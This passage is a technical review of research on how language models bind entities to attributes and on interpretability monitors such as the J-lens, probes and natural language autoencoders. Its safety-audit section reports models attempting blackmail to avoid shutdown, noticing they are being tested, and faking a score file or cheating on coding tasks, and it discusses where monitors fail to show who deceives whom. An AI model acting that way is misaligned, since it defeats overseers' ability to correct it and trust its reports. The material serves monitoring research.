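The evidence for the last two stages comes from an experiment by Prakash and colleagues. In one story, the first drink was beer and the second was coffee, and the right answer was coffee. In another, the right answer was tea, which came first. They copied the vector at the final token from the second story into the first. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the vector already contained the drink. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the right answer to neither story. At those layers, the vector must have contained something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the first story.

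The researchers used 80 two-character stories for which the model answered correctly. They found similar mechanisms in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. When a story states that one character can see the other's actions, the model seems to create another label for that relation and use it to update what the first character believes. With only two characters per story, the researchers could not determine exactly what information this step retrieves.

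### Three routes to the answer

Order is a reliable guide when there are only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups of related words and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. For the question "What does Ann love?", they are:

- **Positional:** the model represents that Ann is in the second clause and retrieves the food from that clause.
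- **Lexical:** the model looks for the food whose vector contains a trace of "Ann".
- **Reflexive:** the model has a pointer to the word "pie" itself and uses it to retrieve that word.

The reflexive route is useful for a question such as "Who loves pie?", even though it sounds circular. Attention in these models only reads earlier positions, and "Ann" comes before "pie", so the vector at "Ann" can't contain a trace of "pie", which rules out lexical matching. The model has to work out which name goes with "pie" in an earlier step, and the pointer carries the result to the position where the model answers.

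The three routes normally lead to the same word. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of prompts like these.

| Clause | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Person in the question | Tim | Ann |
| Right answer | tea | pie |

They copied the vector at the last position of the second prompt into the model's run on the first prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer. If the vector contains "second clause", the model should answer "jam". If it contains "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the first prompt. If it contains a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie".

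An answer of "pie" could also mean that the vector already contained the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which does not occur in the first. The copied vector did not produce "cod", but a vector copied one layer later did, so the earlier vector contained a pointer that only works if the text includes the word.

In Gemma-2-2b with 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many other answers came from groups near the one the positional route indicated, so the positional signal was still present but imprecise. The lexical and reflexive routes mattered more there. The lexical route dominated when the answer was the last word of its group, and the reflexive route dominated when it was the first. The same general pattern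 held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

They summarized the combination in a formula that gives each group i a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R].

i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive routes indicate, and each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve around i_P, and its width σ is greater in the middle of the list. The group next to i_P gets 14% of the peak value when σ is half a group, but 88% when σ is two groups, so position alone can then hardly separate neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive terms each favour a single group.

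After an intervention, the formula's probability distribution matched the model's with a similarity score of 0.95, which is not the share of answers the formula predicts correctly. A rule that puts all the probability on the group indicated by position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely. That rule is easy to beat because it gives neighbouring groups no probability. The bell curve without the other two routes scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word of the group was the answer.

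An average over all inputs would hide that position works well in some places and badly in others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, address this problem by sorting inputs by whether an explanation of the model holds for them. They trained a network to evaluate a formula of the form "(A and B) or C". One location in the network seemed to contain the answer in about 78% of interventions. It did so mainly for inputs where A and B were not both true, because the formula then reduces to C.

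Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put irrelevant sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical route weakened. They suggest this may be one reason language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### What attention heads match

The lookback account predicts that queries and keys contain matching labels. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for them in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Their prompts put nine items in nine lettered boxes and asked which box contained a particular item. To isolate the order label, they multiplied queries by keys and compared the average for boxes in the right place in the list with the average for the others:

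ΔC = E[q kᵀ | order matches] − E[q kᵀ | order does not match].

Anything that contributes equally to both averages cancels out. The remaining matrix shows which directions in the query and the key must align for the head to detect a match in order. Lee and colleagues found the lexical directions in a similar way, by changing which item the question was about.

Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and item identity nine or ten. Swapping either component between two boxes' keys moved some of the attention from one box to the other. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random components of the same size did almost nothing. The two routes therefore have separate, identifiable parts in the attention score. These tests measured attention, not the final answer, and some of the score remained unexplained. The method also finds only features researchers have thought to look for.

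The small number of dimensions may help explain why positions become harder to distinguish in long lists. Suppose the order labels were evenly spaced around a circle. The cosine similarity between neighbouring labels, where 1 is a perfect match, would be 0 for four labels, 0.81 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. Real labels need not form a circle, and if they lay along an open curve, those at the ends would each have only one close neighbour. That would fit the better performance at the ends of a list.

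### How many pairings, and which ones fail

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairings a model can recall at once. They listed K words, assigned a task to each and then asked for the task of one of them, sometimes after a block of irrelevant tokens. Their main measure, K₅₀, is the number of pairs at which recall falls halfway from the model's score on a single pair to chance. Across 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, it followed

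K₅₀ = c · N^0.82,

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore multiplied the estimate by about 1.8.

Training method seems to matter as well as size. In a coarser test of 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, the median halfway point was 3 pairs for models trained with older methods and 16 for those trained with newer ones. The Pythia models, which used older methods, stayed between 3 and 6 pairs as their size increased 29-fold. But among the smaller models, Ravulapalli and Chadha found no detectable effect of training method after controlling for size, though only three of those models used newer methods.

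Language models can exceed these numbers. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) gave newer models lists of names and cities and asked where people lived. Qwen3-VL models were still right about 98% of the time with 400 pairs. The halfway point is also a low standard, because a model that recalls a single pair 95% of the time, with chance at 4%, is right only about half the time at that point.

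Ravulapalli and Chadha found that overlap between entities' vectors, which is superposition in the interpretability sense, added little to predictions of individual errors in seven models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions based only on an entity's place in the list scored between 0.593 and 0.843. Adding the overlap of its vector with the others changed the score by between −0.0005 and +0.0048. When a model gave a wrong answer, it chose the task of the most similar entity 12 to 19% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

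In these tests, models recalled the beginning of the list best. Unlike in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, recall did not improve again at the end, possibly because 256 irrelevant tokens separated the list from the question.

The result counts against the idea that similar entities cause most of the errors, but binding IDs that are too close together could still be a cause. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured the overlap of whole entity vectors, whereas Feng and Steinhardt found confusion when the binding IDs were close together. If binding IDs in the middle of a list are harder to distinguish, position in the list would predict errors for that reason.

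### When the right pairing is still readable

A recall score cannot show why a model fails. Suppose the model retains a pairing with probability s, can access a retained pairing with probability a, and otherwise guesses, with a chance b of being right. Then

recall = b + (1 − b) · s · a.

With b = 0.04, a recall of 0.52 means s · a = 0.5. The model could have lost half the pairings, or kept them all but failed to access half.

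Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, looked for pairings that a model had kept but not used. They gave 16 models lists of eight pairs, followed by 64 random tokens and a question. They then used a linear probe to try to read the right answer from the residual stream at the end of the question. Fourteen models made enough errors for a reliable measurement. On the trials these models got wrong, the probe's accuracy was on average 0.196 above the 0.125 expected from guessing among the eight listed answers. The median accuracy was 0.29, so for a typical model the probe missed the right answer on most of these trials. For four models, it found the right answer on more than half.

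To test whether the probe had learned to pick out a recent or prominent word, the researchers kept the list the same and changed which entity the question was about. The probe's output tended to change accordingly in 15 of the 16 models, so it depended on information specific to the question.

They then tried to correct the answers. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they moved the vector at the last position from the average activity for the model's answer towards the average for the probe's answer. They did not tell the system which answer was right. With six pairs and 256 irrelevant tokens, accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. The table shows five of them.

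| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.323 | 0.752 | 0.93 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.487 | 0.760 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.472 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.247 | 0.287 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.890 | 0.897 | 0.94 |

Random changes of the same size corrected only 2 to 18% of errors. The last column shows the drawback of steering with the probe, which was sometimes wrong when the model was right. In DeepSeek-Coder, even steering towards the known right answer corrected only 18% of errors, so the chosen layer had little effect on that model's output.

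The experiment shows that in many failures, usable information about the right answer had reached the last position. It does not show that the intervention repaired the binding, because the added direction represents an answer word and could correct the output without involving the labels. A more direct test would change an entity's or attribute's label on a failed trial and check whether the model then retrieved the right answer by itself.

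The finding also depends on the task. When a later instruction replaced an earlier assignment, or an assignment applied only in one part of the text, the probe did little better than guessing on the examples Pythia-1.4B got wrong. In the original task, disagreement between the probe and the model was a better sign of an error than the model's low confidence, but not clearly better than its output entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that needs no probe.

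### How training changes the mechanism

Buzeta and colleagues noticed that vision-language models often retrieve information from text better than the language models they are built on. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% on a text-only task, for example, while Qwen3-8B scored 62.6%.

To find out why, the researchers trained a small transformer on a two-step task. The text listed coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, and then assigned an item to each shape. The model had to name the item that went with a given colour. It learned to answer perfectly for lists of up to eight shapes but scored only 37.2% on longer ones. They then replaced the written list of shapes with pictures, and later trained the model on a mixture of pictures and text. Its score on longer text lists rose to 69.5%, even though it had never trained on more than eight objects.

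Buzeta and colleagues used the intervention from Gur-Arieh and colleagues and found that the text-only model relied almost entirely on position. After training on images, it relied mainly on lexical matching, which Buzeta's team calls symbolic binding because it also applies to images. They suggest this happened because a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position in a sequence doesn't help the model.

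Images also take up many tokens, so training on longer inputs might have been enough to produce the improvement. When the researchers inserted filler into the text instead of using images, the score on longer lists rose to 57.5%. This gain was nearly two-thirds of the gain from images, but the model still relied mostly on position. Using filler and images together raised the score to 83.6%. Longer inputs therefore explain much of the improvement in accuracy, but not the change in mechanism.

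In the image-trained model, the vector at the word for a shape came to contain the shape's colour. In the text-only model, that vector contained little information about colour, because the model matched positions in the list without ever forming a representation of, say, a green circle. A probe for colour at the shape words could therefore miss a pairing that the text-only model was using correctly.

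Among released Qwen models, the ratio of lexical to positional effects was higher in each vision-language version. It rose from 1.38 to 1.50 in Qwen 2, from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen 2.5 and from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen 3. These versions may also differ in other parts of their training, so the small model is better evidence that images caused the change.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, use "symbolic" in a different sense, to describe a representation that does not depend on which words are involved. A binding ID that stands for "second pair" is symbolic in this sense, but Buzeta and colleagues would call its use positional.

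Li and Webb trained small networks on sequences of two entity-attribute pairs followed by one of the entities. They swapped the binding IDs and counted how often the network's answer switched to the other attribute. It switched 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens and nearly every time with larger vocabularies. A vocabulary that small allows only a few hundred sequences, which a network can memorize without learning a general method. The switching rate also fell, from 100% to 44%, when each token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute.

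A network without attention, which received all the tokens at once, also switched 100% of the time. Li and Webb conclude that varied training data matters more than architecture. They tested only small networks and two pairs, and they do not know how the network without attention implements the mechanism.

The other task required networks to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB with new tokens. Some networks with a small vocabulary gave correct answers when interventions on the abstract pattern still had little effect. They developed the symbolic mechanism only after much more training. Good performance on new examples therefore did not show which mechanism a network was using.

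### Comparing binding IDs with synchrony

A binding ID marks which attribute belongs to which entity, much as von der Malsburg proposed that spike timing marks which features belong together in the brain. Shadlen and Movshon's questions about what assigns such a label and what reads it therefore also apply to binding IDs.

Researchers can say much more about what reads a binding ID. An attention head multiplies a query by each key, and Lee and colleagues identified the parts of the two vectors that have to match. A neuron that detects synchrony between "red" and "square" is in effect a "red square" neuron, so each combination would need its own detector. An attention head avoids this problem because it compares labels in the same way whether they belong to Pete and jam or to Ann and pie.

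It is less clear how the model assigns the label. Feng and Steinhardt studied how labels affect answers, not how the model creates them. Prakash and colleagues found order labels first at the characters and containers and then at the drinks. This suggests that the model copies the labels to the drinks, but to do so it must already have worked out which drink goes with which character. Their stories make this easy because each character's actions have their own sentence. In "Ann, who baked Pete a pie, loves jam", a model that joined each name to the nearest food would match Pete with the pie and might fail to match Ann with the jam. The system has to work out the grouping in such a sentence before it can label it, as with the overlapping arrows in Shadlen and Movshon's drawing.

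The number of labels has no obvious fixed limit, while only a few groups fit into one cycle of a 40 Hz rhythm. But binding IDs become harder to tell apart as their values get closer, and order labels are unreliable in the middle of a list of 20.

Models that handle hundreds of pairs probably depend heavily on lexical matching, which doesn't need a separate label. The vector at "pie" contains a trace of "Ann", so the model can use the name to find the pie. This is closer to storing features in the same place than to marking them with a shared signal, and it works only if the name identifies one entity. Gur-Arieh et al. and Buzeta et al. used each name only once in a list, so they did not test how well models cope when two people are called Ann.

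## Reading concepts without roles in a safety monitor

Language models track which attribute belongs to which entity, but researchers found the signals with short prompts whose answers they already knew. Someone monitoring a model in use doesn't know in advance what to look for, so they need a readout that works on any text. In July 2026 Anthropic published one, the J-lens, which turns a vector from inside a model into a ranked list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and its first uses in safety audits.

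### Global workspace theory

Gurnee and colleagues started from a theory of the brain that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, for vision, language, movement and so on, which work in parallel and largely on their own. A small part of their information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them. A person can then report that information, hold it in mind and reason with it. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), summarise the neural version they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. About 250 ms after a stimulus appears, neurons with long-range connections suddenly amplify one representation and share it across the cortex. The workspace can attend to only one representation at a time.

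That limit would help with binding, as attending to one object at a time does, but not with representing relations. To represent that one person deceived another, the workspace has to hold both people at once, along with something that marks who deceived whom.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations in Claude models that play a similar part, starting with the ones a model can put into words. Their claim is about function, and Anthropic's shorter summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), leaves open whether Claude feels anything.

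### How the J-lens works

The method measures how a small change in the vector at one layer would affect what the model outputs, now or later in the text. For layer ℓ, it computes

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t),

where h_ℓ(t) is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. Each derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian, that gives the effect of every number in the first vector on every number in the second. The average covers many positions in 1,000 passages of text. To read a vector h, the lens applies this matrix and then the model's own final step, W_U, which gives every token a score:

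lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here, norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens form the list. Each token has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector.

The J-space consists of the weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It is not a fixed set of dimensions. A model has more tokens than dimensions, so the J-lens vectors together can span the entire residual stream. The J-space is small because it includes only combinations of a few vectors at a time. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in a model's activity.

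This small part has a large effect on some tasks. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens before it answers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component with "ant", the answer changed to 6. In another test, the model silently chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers replaced the model's representation of its choice with the representation of an alternative. Swapping only the J-space part put the alternative among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else.

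Other tasks bypass the J-space. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space, the model named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A model can therefore use information that the lens misses, or that the J-space also contains but the task doesn't need to read from there. The roles in a sentence could be such information.

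### What the safety audits found

In one audit, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" (as the fragment "black") at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for words like these, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. The listed words therefore reflected something that affected the model's behaviour.

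In another audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. The researchers also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in earlier training. The lens showed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" at the start of this model's replies to ordinary coding requests, but essentially none of these words for a comparison model.

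However, "fake" and "fraud" also appeared, along with "injection" and "poison", when Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results. In that case someone else was trying to deceive the model. For the coding model, Gurnee and colleagues counted how often words from a fixed list, including "fake" and "fraud", ranked in the lens's top ten. That count would also rise for a model that had recognised a fraud. The count worked in their experiment because the coding requests contained no deception for the model to recognise.

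The researchers could interpret both cases from context, because one set of words appeared inside search results and the other at the word "I" in the model's own reply. Position is a useful clue, but a model can also represent a user's dishonesty while writing its own reply. In that case, the position of "fake" won't show who is deceiving whom.

### The open question about roles

Gurnee and colleagues describe this problem as a limitation of their method. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows which concepts are present, but not how they are related. The researchers think the model may well compose concepts into relations or assign them roles in ways the lens can't show. When they gave lens output to an automated auditor, they told it to treat the words as "a bag of ideas, not a sentence".

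The averaging in the J-lens gives a reason to expect this loss. Suppose a model marks a doctor as the person who treated someone. The mark should make "doctor" a likelier answer to "Who treated someone?" and a less likely answer to "Who was treated?". If g is the direction that favours "doctor" in both contexts and r is the direction of the mark, the derivatives are g + r in the first context and g − r in the second. Their average is

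½ (g + r) + ½ (g − r) = g.

The J-lens vector for "doctor" would then contain nothing about the role. Real text won't balance the two contexts exactly, so some of r may remain, but the procedure favours what a concept contributes regardless of its role.

In the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long raise the related possibility that a model's true workspace contains separate representations for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to. No single token means "dog as agent", so the J-lens has no vector for it. These representations would resemble the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas described, with one copy of a concept for each role.

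Dehaene and Naccache don't discuss roles directly, but they suggest that the 25 or so words active at once may describe a single object or scene. Later experiments by Gurnee and colleagues fit this, since only one or two unrelated words from a list were present at any one layer. If so, someone reading the lens would have few unrelated ideas to confuse. They could still misread a single idea such as "the model plans to deceive the user", because the active words don't show who plans to deceive whom.

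Dehaene and Naccache also note that J-space activity is "spiky", as they would expect from a system that imitates discrete symbols. In their view, human conscious thought combines such symbols into the structures of language and mathematics. Spiky activity is consistent with the model having symbols, but it is not evidence that the model combines them.

### A test with doctors and lawyers

Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the J-space contains roles in three open models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Their sentences describe an event with an agent, who does something, and a patient, to whom it is done. In English the agent usually comes first, so a probe could appear to detect roles when it only detects word order. To prevent this, each person appears in both roles and in both positions in the sentence. The table shows one family of four sentences. After each, the model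 had to answer "Who treated someone?", and the last column gives the log-odds of "doctor" against "lawyer", log(P(doctor) / P(lawyer)).

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Score for "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | −2.38 |

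The sign is correct in every row, so the model parsed the sentences correctly. Its confidence is lower when the lawyer treats someone, perhaps because doctors usually do the treating. The full set had 600 families for each model, with three pairs of people and four constructions: active and passive sentences, clefts ("It was the doctor who..."), relative clauses, and sentences about giving something to someone.

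### Decoding the roles

Dawlah and colleagues took the vector at the end of each sentence, about three-quarters of the way through the model's layers, and split it into a J-space part, made of up to 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. They then trained linear probes to tell whether a person was the agent or the patient, which guessing would get right half the time.

| Model | Full residual stream | Remainder outside the J-space | Random subspace of equal size | J-space |
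|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.643 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.589 | 0.573 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.590 | 0.574 |

Qwen's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so almost any small part of it will lose information. The random subspace controls for this because it has the same number of dimensions as the J-space part. Most of the drop comes from size alone, since the J-space scored only 0.016 to 0.056 below the random subspace. The table therefore provides little evidence that the model keeps roles out of the J-space, and no evidence that the J-space is a good place to look for them.

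The control is also an imperfect match, because the random subspace uses the same directions for every sentence, whereas the J-space part uses whichever J-lens vectors fit that sentence best. The fixed directions may be easier for a linear probe to read. A fairer control would rotate all the J-lens vectors at random and choose the 16 rotated vectors that best fit each sentence. Gurnee and colleagues used rotated J-lens vectors as a control when they studied attention heads.

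The timing of the question may matter more. Dawlah and colleagues put it after the sentence, and a transformer's vectors can't depend on later text, so at the point they examined, the model had not yet been asked about roles. Gurnee and colleagues found that what a model is asked affects what enters the J-space. They showed a model the same passage after different questions, and "past" appeared in the lens only when the question was about the time of the events, although the model used the right tense either way. Roles might also enter the J-space when a question about them comes first. The test with doctors and lawyers is more informative about monitoring a model as it reads than about monitoring it as it reasons about who did what.

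### New pairs of people

A probe that has learned what an agent is should also work on people who weren't in its training data. Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on two of three pairs, such as doctor and nurse, and teacher and student, and tested them on the third, driver and passenger. At the end of the sentence, accuracy was 0.283 for the full residual stream and 0.320 for the J-space. Both are well below chance, so the probes had learned something systematic that gave mostly wrong answers for new people. Reversing every answer from the residual-stream probe would have made it right 72% of the time.

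Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the probing set-up, since it affected every input. Even so, the accuracies of about 0.98 show only that a probe can read roles for people it was trained on, and an auditor can't train one on every pair that might come up. The failure also weakens some of the checks on the main result. When the researchers repeated the Gemma-3-12B test with different random subspaces and at an early layer, they got accuracies of about 0.32, so these checks seem to have used the set-up that failed.

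At the word for the person, transfer was better.

| Model | Full residual stream | Random subspace of equal size | J-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.594 | 0.713 | 0.524 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.644 | 0.613 | 0.514 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.601 | 0.575 | 0.510 |

These numbers are better than they look. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" both begin with "The doctor", so the vector at "doctor" is identical in the two sentences and can't contain the role. When the doctor comes second, the earlier words determine the role. For active and passive sentences, the best possible probe at this word would therefore be right only 75% of the time.

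The J-space stayed close to chance while every other input did better. This is the best evidence that the J-space lacks a general signal for roles, but the estimate depends on only three pairs. Qwen's random subspace also did better than the full residual stream that contains it, so accuracy doesn't measure only how much information an input contains. With so few pairs, it also depends on how easily a probe picks up details of the people it trained on.

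A linear probe could miss a code that multiplies roles and people, as in Smolensky's tensor product. Dawlah and colleagues therefore tried a quadratic probe on the J-space at the same word. It scored 0.522 on Qwen and 0.449 on Gemma-3-12B, so a simple multiplicative code doesn't explain the linear probe's failure.

### Steering the answer

In the next experiment, Dawlah and colleagues tried to change the roles by adding a direction to the residual stream to push a person towards the agent role, or subtracting it to push towards the patient role. The binding score is the average amount by which these two pushes shrink the gap between the person's scores in the agent sentences and the patient sentences. In the example family, "doctor" averages 8.56 in the agent sentences and −1.69 in the patient sentences, a gap of 10.25. A push that turned the doctor into the agent would shrink the gap mainly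 by raising the score in the patient sentences, and the opposite push should shrink it mainly by lowering the score in the agent sentences. A push that adds 1 to every score makes "doctor" a likelier answer but leaves the gap unchanged, so a change in the answer isn't enough to show that the roles changed.

On Gemma-3-12B, the pushes moved the answers by +0.94 and −0.99, while a random direction moved them by −0.01, but the gap hardly changed. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push had a binding score of −0.181, which means the gap grew slightly. A push along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence, such as a chef, had a score of −0.216. Qwen's answers didn't follow the direction of the push.

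Dawlah and colleagues conclude that these directions affect what a model reports about roles without affecting the roles themselves. The way they found the directions offers a simpler explanation. They calculated which change in activity would make the model name one person instead of the other, then averaged over sentences in which that person was the agent and sentences in which that person was the patient. The result is mainly a direction for saying "doctor", so we would expect it to have a similar effect in both kinds of sentence. An alternative method that compared the two roles directly gave unstable directions at the end of the sentence. Their procedure also doesn't confine the push to the J-space, so it's unclear how much the experiment shows about the J-space in particular.

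A separate check on the editing method failed on all three models. Swapping the J-lens components for "doctor" and "nurse" should make "nurse" a more likely answer. Dawlah and colleagues required its probability to rise by at least 0.05, but the largest rise was 0.0048. Gurnee and colleagues had succeeded with similar swaps, but they changed every token position over a range of layers, while Dawlah and colleagues changed one position at one layer. The model could still have used information about "doctor" from other positions or layers. Because the edit failed to replace the person, it provides little evidence about whether a similar edit could change the person's role.

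### Removing the J-space

In the last experiment, Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions and measured the damage. Removing activity can harm any task, so they compared the question about roles with a recall question, which asked who matched a professional description. Their measure was

binding-specific loss = share of role margin lost − share of recall margin lost,

where the margin is how strongly the model favours the right answer. If the role margin falls by 30% and the recall margin by 5%, the loss is 0.25. The table gives the results for removal at the word for the person.

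| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Loss, J-space removed | Loss, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

Removal at the end of the sentence had almost no effect on any model. Removal at the word for the person clearly damaged binding in Gemma-3-27B-IT, and the result held with two other versions of the lens. This model is the only one of the three with instruction tuning, and it is larger than the other Gemma model, so either difference could explain the damage.

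Dawlah and colleagues count the results for the other two models as negative. This is reasonable for Qwen, since the edit changed the activity about five times as much as the random edit did and still caused little damage. Gemma-3-12B lost almost as much as the larger Gemma model, but the researchers set that result aside because the role and recall questions were not equally difficult for it and removing random directions also did some damage. Those problems make the result inconclusive, so binding may depend on the J-space in one model or in two.

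The J-space could contribute to binding without containing roles, which could explain why removing parts of it damaged Gemma-3-27B-IT even though probes found almost no role information in those parts. When the doctor comes first in an active or passive sentence, the vector at "doctor" can't contain the role yet, but later steps may use that vector to identify the person or may read a binding ID from it. Removing the identity or the binding ID would then stop the model from connecting the person to the event, but a probe for roles wouldn't detect either one.

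### Monitors that report relations

These disputes make little practical difference for a monitor that shows its operator a list of words, because the list can't express roles even if the J-space contains them. A monitor that distinguishes the deceiver from the deceived has to produce a different kind of output.

Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt built one in 2024, which they called propositional probes. For "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a probe of this kind works in three steps:

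1. Small classifiers read the vector at each word and identify names and foods.
2. The method compares each name with each food in a binding subspace, a set of directions in which words that the model has bound together are similar.
3. It matches each name with the most similar food and outputs statements such as *loves(Pete, jam)*.

The probes, trained on simple sentences, also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. In tests with prompt injections, a planted backdoor and gender bias, the probes' statements remained faithful to the text even when the model's answers did not. A monitor that reads the probes therefore has a major advantage over one that reads the answers.

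The probes find only the kinds of statement that someone has prepared them for. Deception also poses a further problem. A name and a food differ in type, so once a probe links "Pete" with "jam", it is clear that Pete loves jam. With deception, either "model" or "user" could be the deceiver, and similarity between them would show that they take part in the same event but not who deceives whom. A probe could instead match each of them to "deceiver" or "deceived", provided that the model represents those roles in a form that the probe can read.

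More recent methods describe activity in phrases or sentences. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, in which one network describes a vector in words and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Gurnee and colleagues developed the oracle lens, which proposes short phrases and assigns each a direction, so that the directions together approximate the original vector. On the blackmail emails, where the J-lens showed the fragment "black", the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him", which identify the executive as the target.

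Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens with natural language autoencoders by having an automated auditor use each to judge 18 claims about six transcripts. The scores were similar for four of the transcripts. The largest difference was on a transcript in which the model saw a rule that rewarded even numbers, then answered 42 when a user asked for an odd number. The auditor scored 10.0 out of 10 with the autoencoders' sentences and 4.5 with the J-lens. One claim was about whether the model registered that its answer had achieved the hidden goal, and the J-lens produced words such as "reward", which don't show whether it did. The comparison favours the autoencoders, though, because the correct answers came from the study that introduced them.

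A network that writes "blackmail him" has to supply a subject and an object even if the vector doesn't specify them, and it could fill them in based on how such stories usually go. Gurnee and colleagues think the oracle lens is less likely to invent roles this way than the autoencoders, because they fix the directions for phrases before training the network that proposes the phrases. The blackmail example can't settle this, since the emails make only one assignment of roles plausible. Dawlah and colleagues suggest testing the autoencoders on Gemma-3-27B-IT. With their sentences, the description should swap the doctor and the lawyer whenever the text swaps their roles.

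| Type of monitor | What it can report | What it cannot report |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens word list | That "deceive", "user" and "plan" are active, and at which words of the text | Who plans to deceive whom |
| Probe for roles | Whether a particular person is agent or patient, for people and events like those in its training | Roles for new people with any reliability, on current evidence |
| Propositional probes | Statements that match an entity with an attribute, from a prepared set | Other kinds of statement, or who acts on whom when both could play either role |
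| Phrases or sentences | A readable claim about who does what | Whether the roles came from the model's activity or from the network that wrote the description |

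## Which tests carry over from brains to AI models

An auditor can rely on a readout such as "the contractor sent the client the password" only if the roles in it come from the model's activity and affect what the model does. Neuroscientists had to show the same two things about synchrony. The table compares seven of their tests with the versions researchers have run on artificial networks.

| Test | What it settled in the brain | Run on models? | What has to change |
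|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs, corrected for guessing | People do mispair features, but much less often than raw error rates suggest | Yes, though general knowledge can answer some of the questions | Score whole families of sentences, with each person in each role |
| Ruling out shared causes of a signal | Contrast explained one apparent case of grouping by synchrony | Partly; the test with doctors and lawyers crossed role with word order | Balance word order, place in a list and typical roles |
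| Changing the grouping while the local input stays fixed | Synchrony in V1 did not distinguish figure from background | Yes, with the same words in opposite roles | Put the deciding words before the position that researchers read |
| Finding what reads the signal | No one identified neurons that read synchrony as a label | Yes, for order labels in attention heads | Follow the signal through to the answer |
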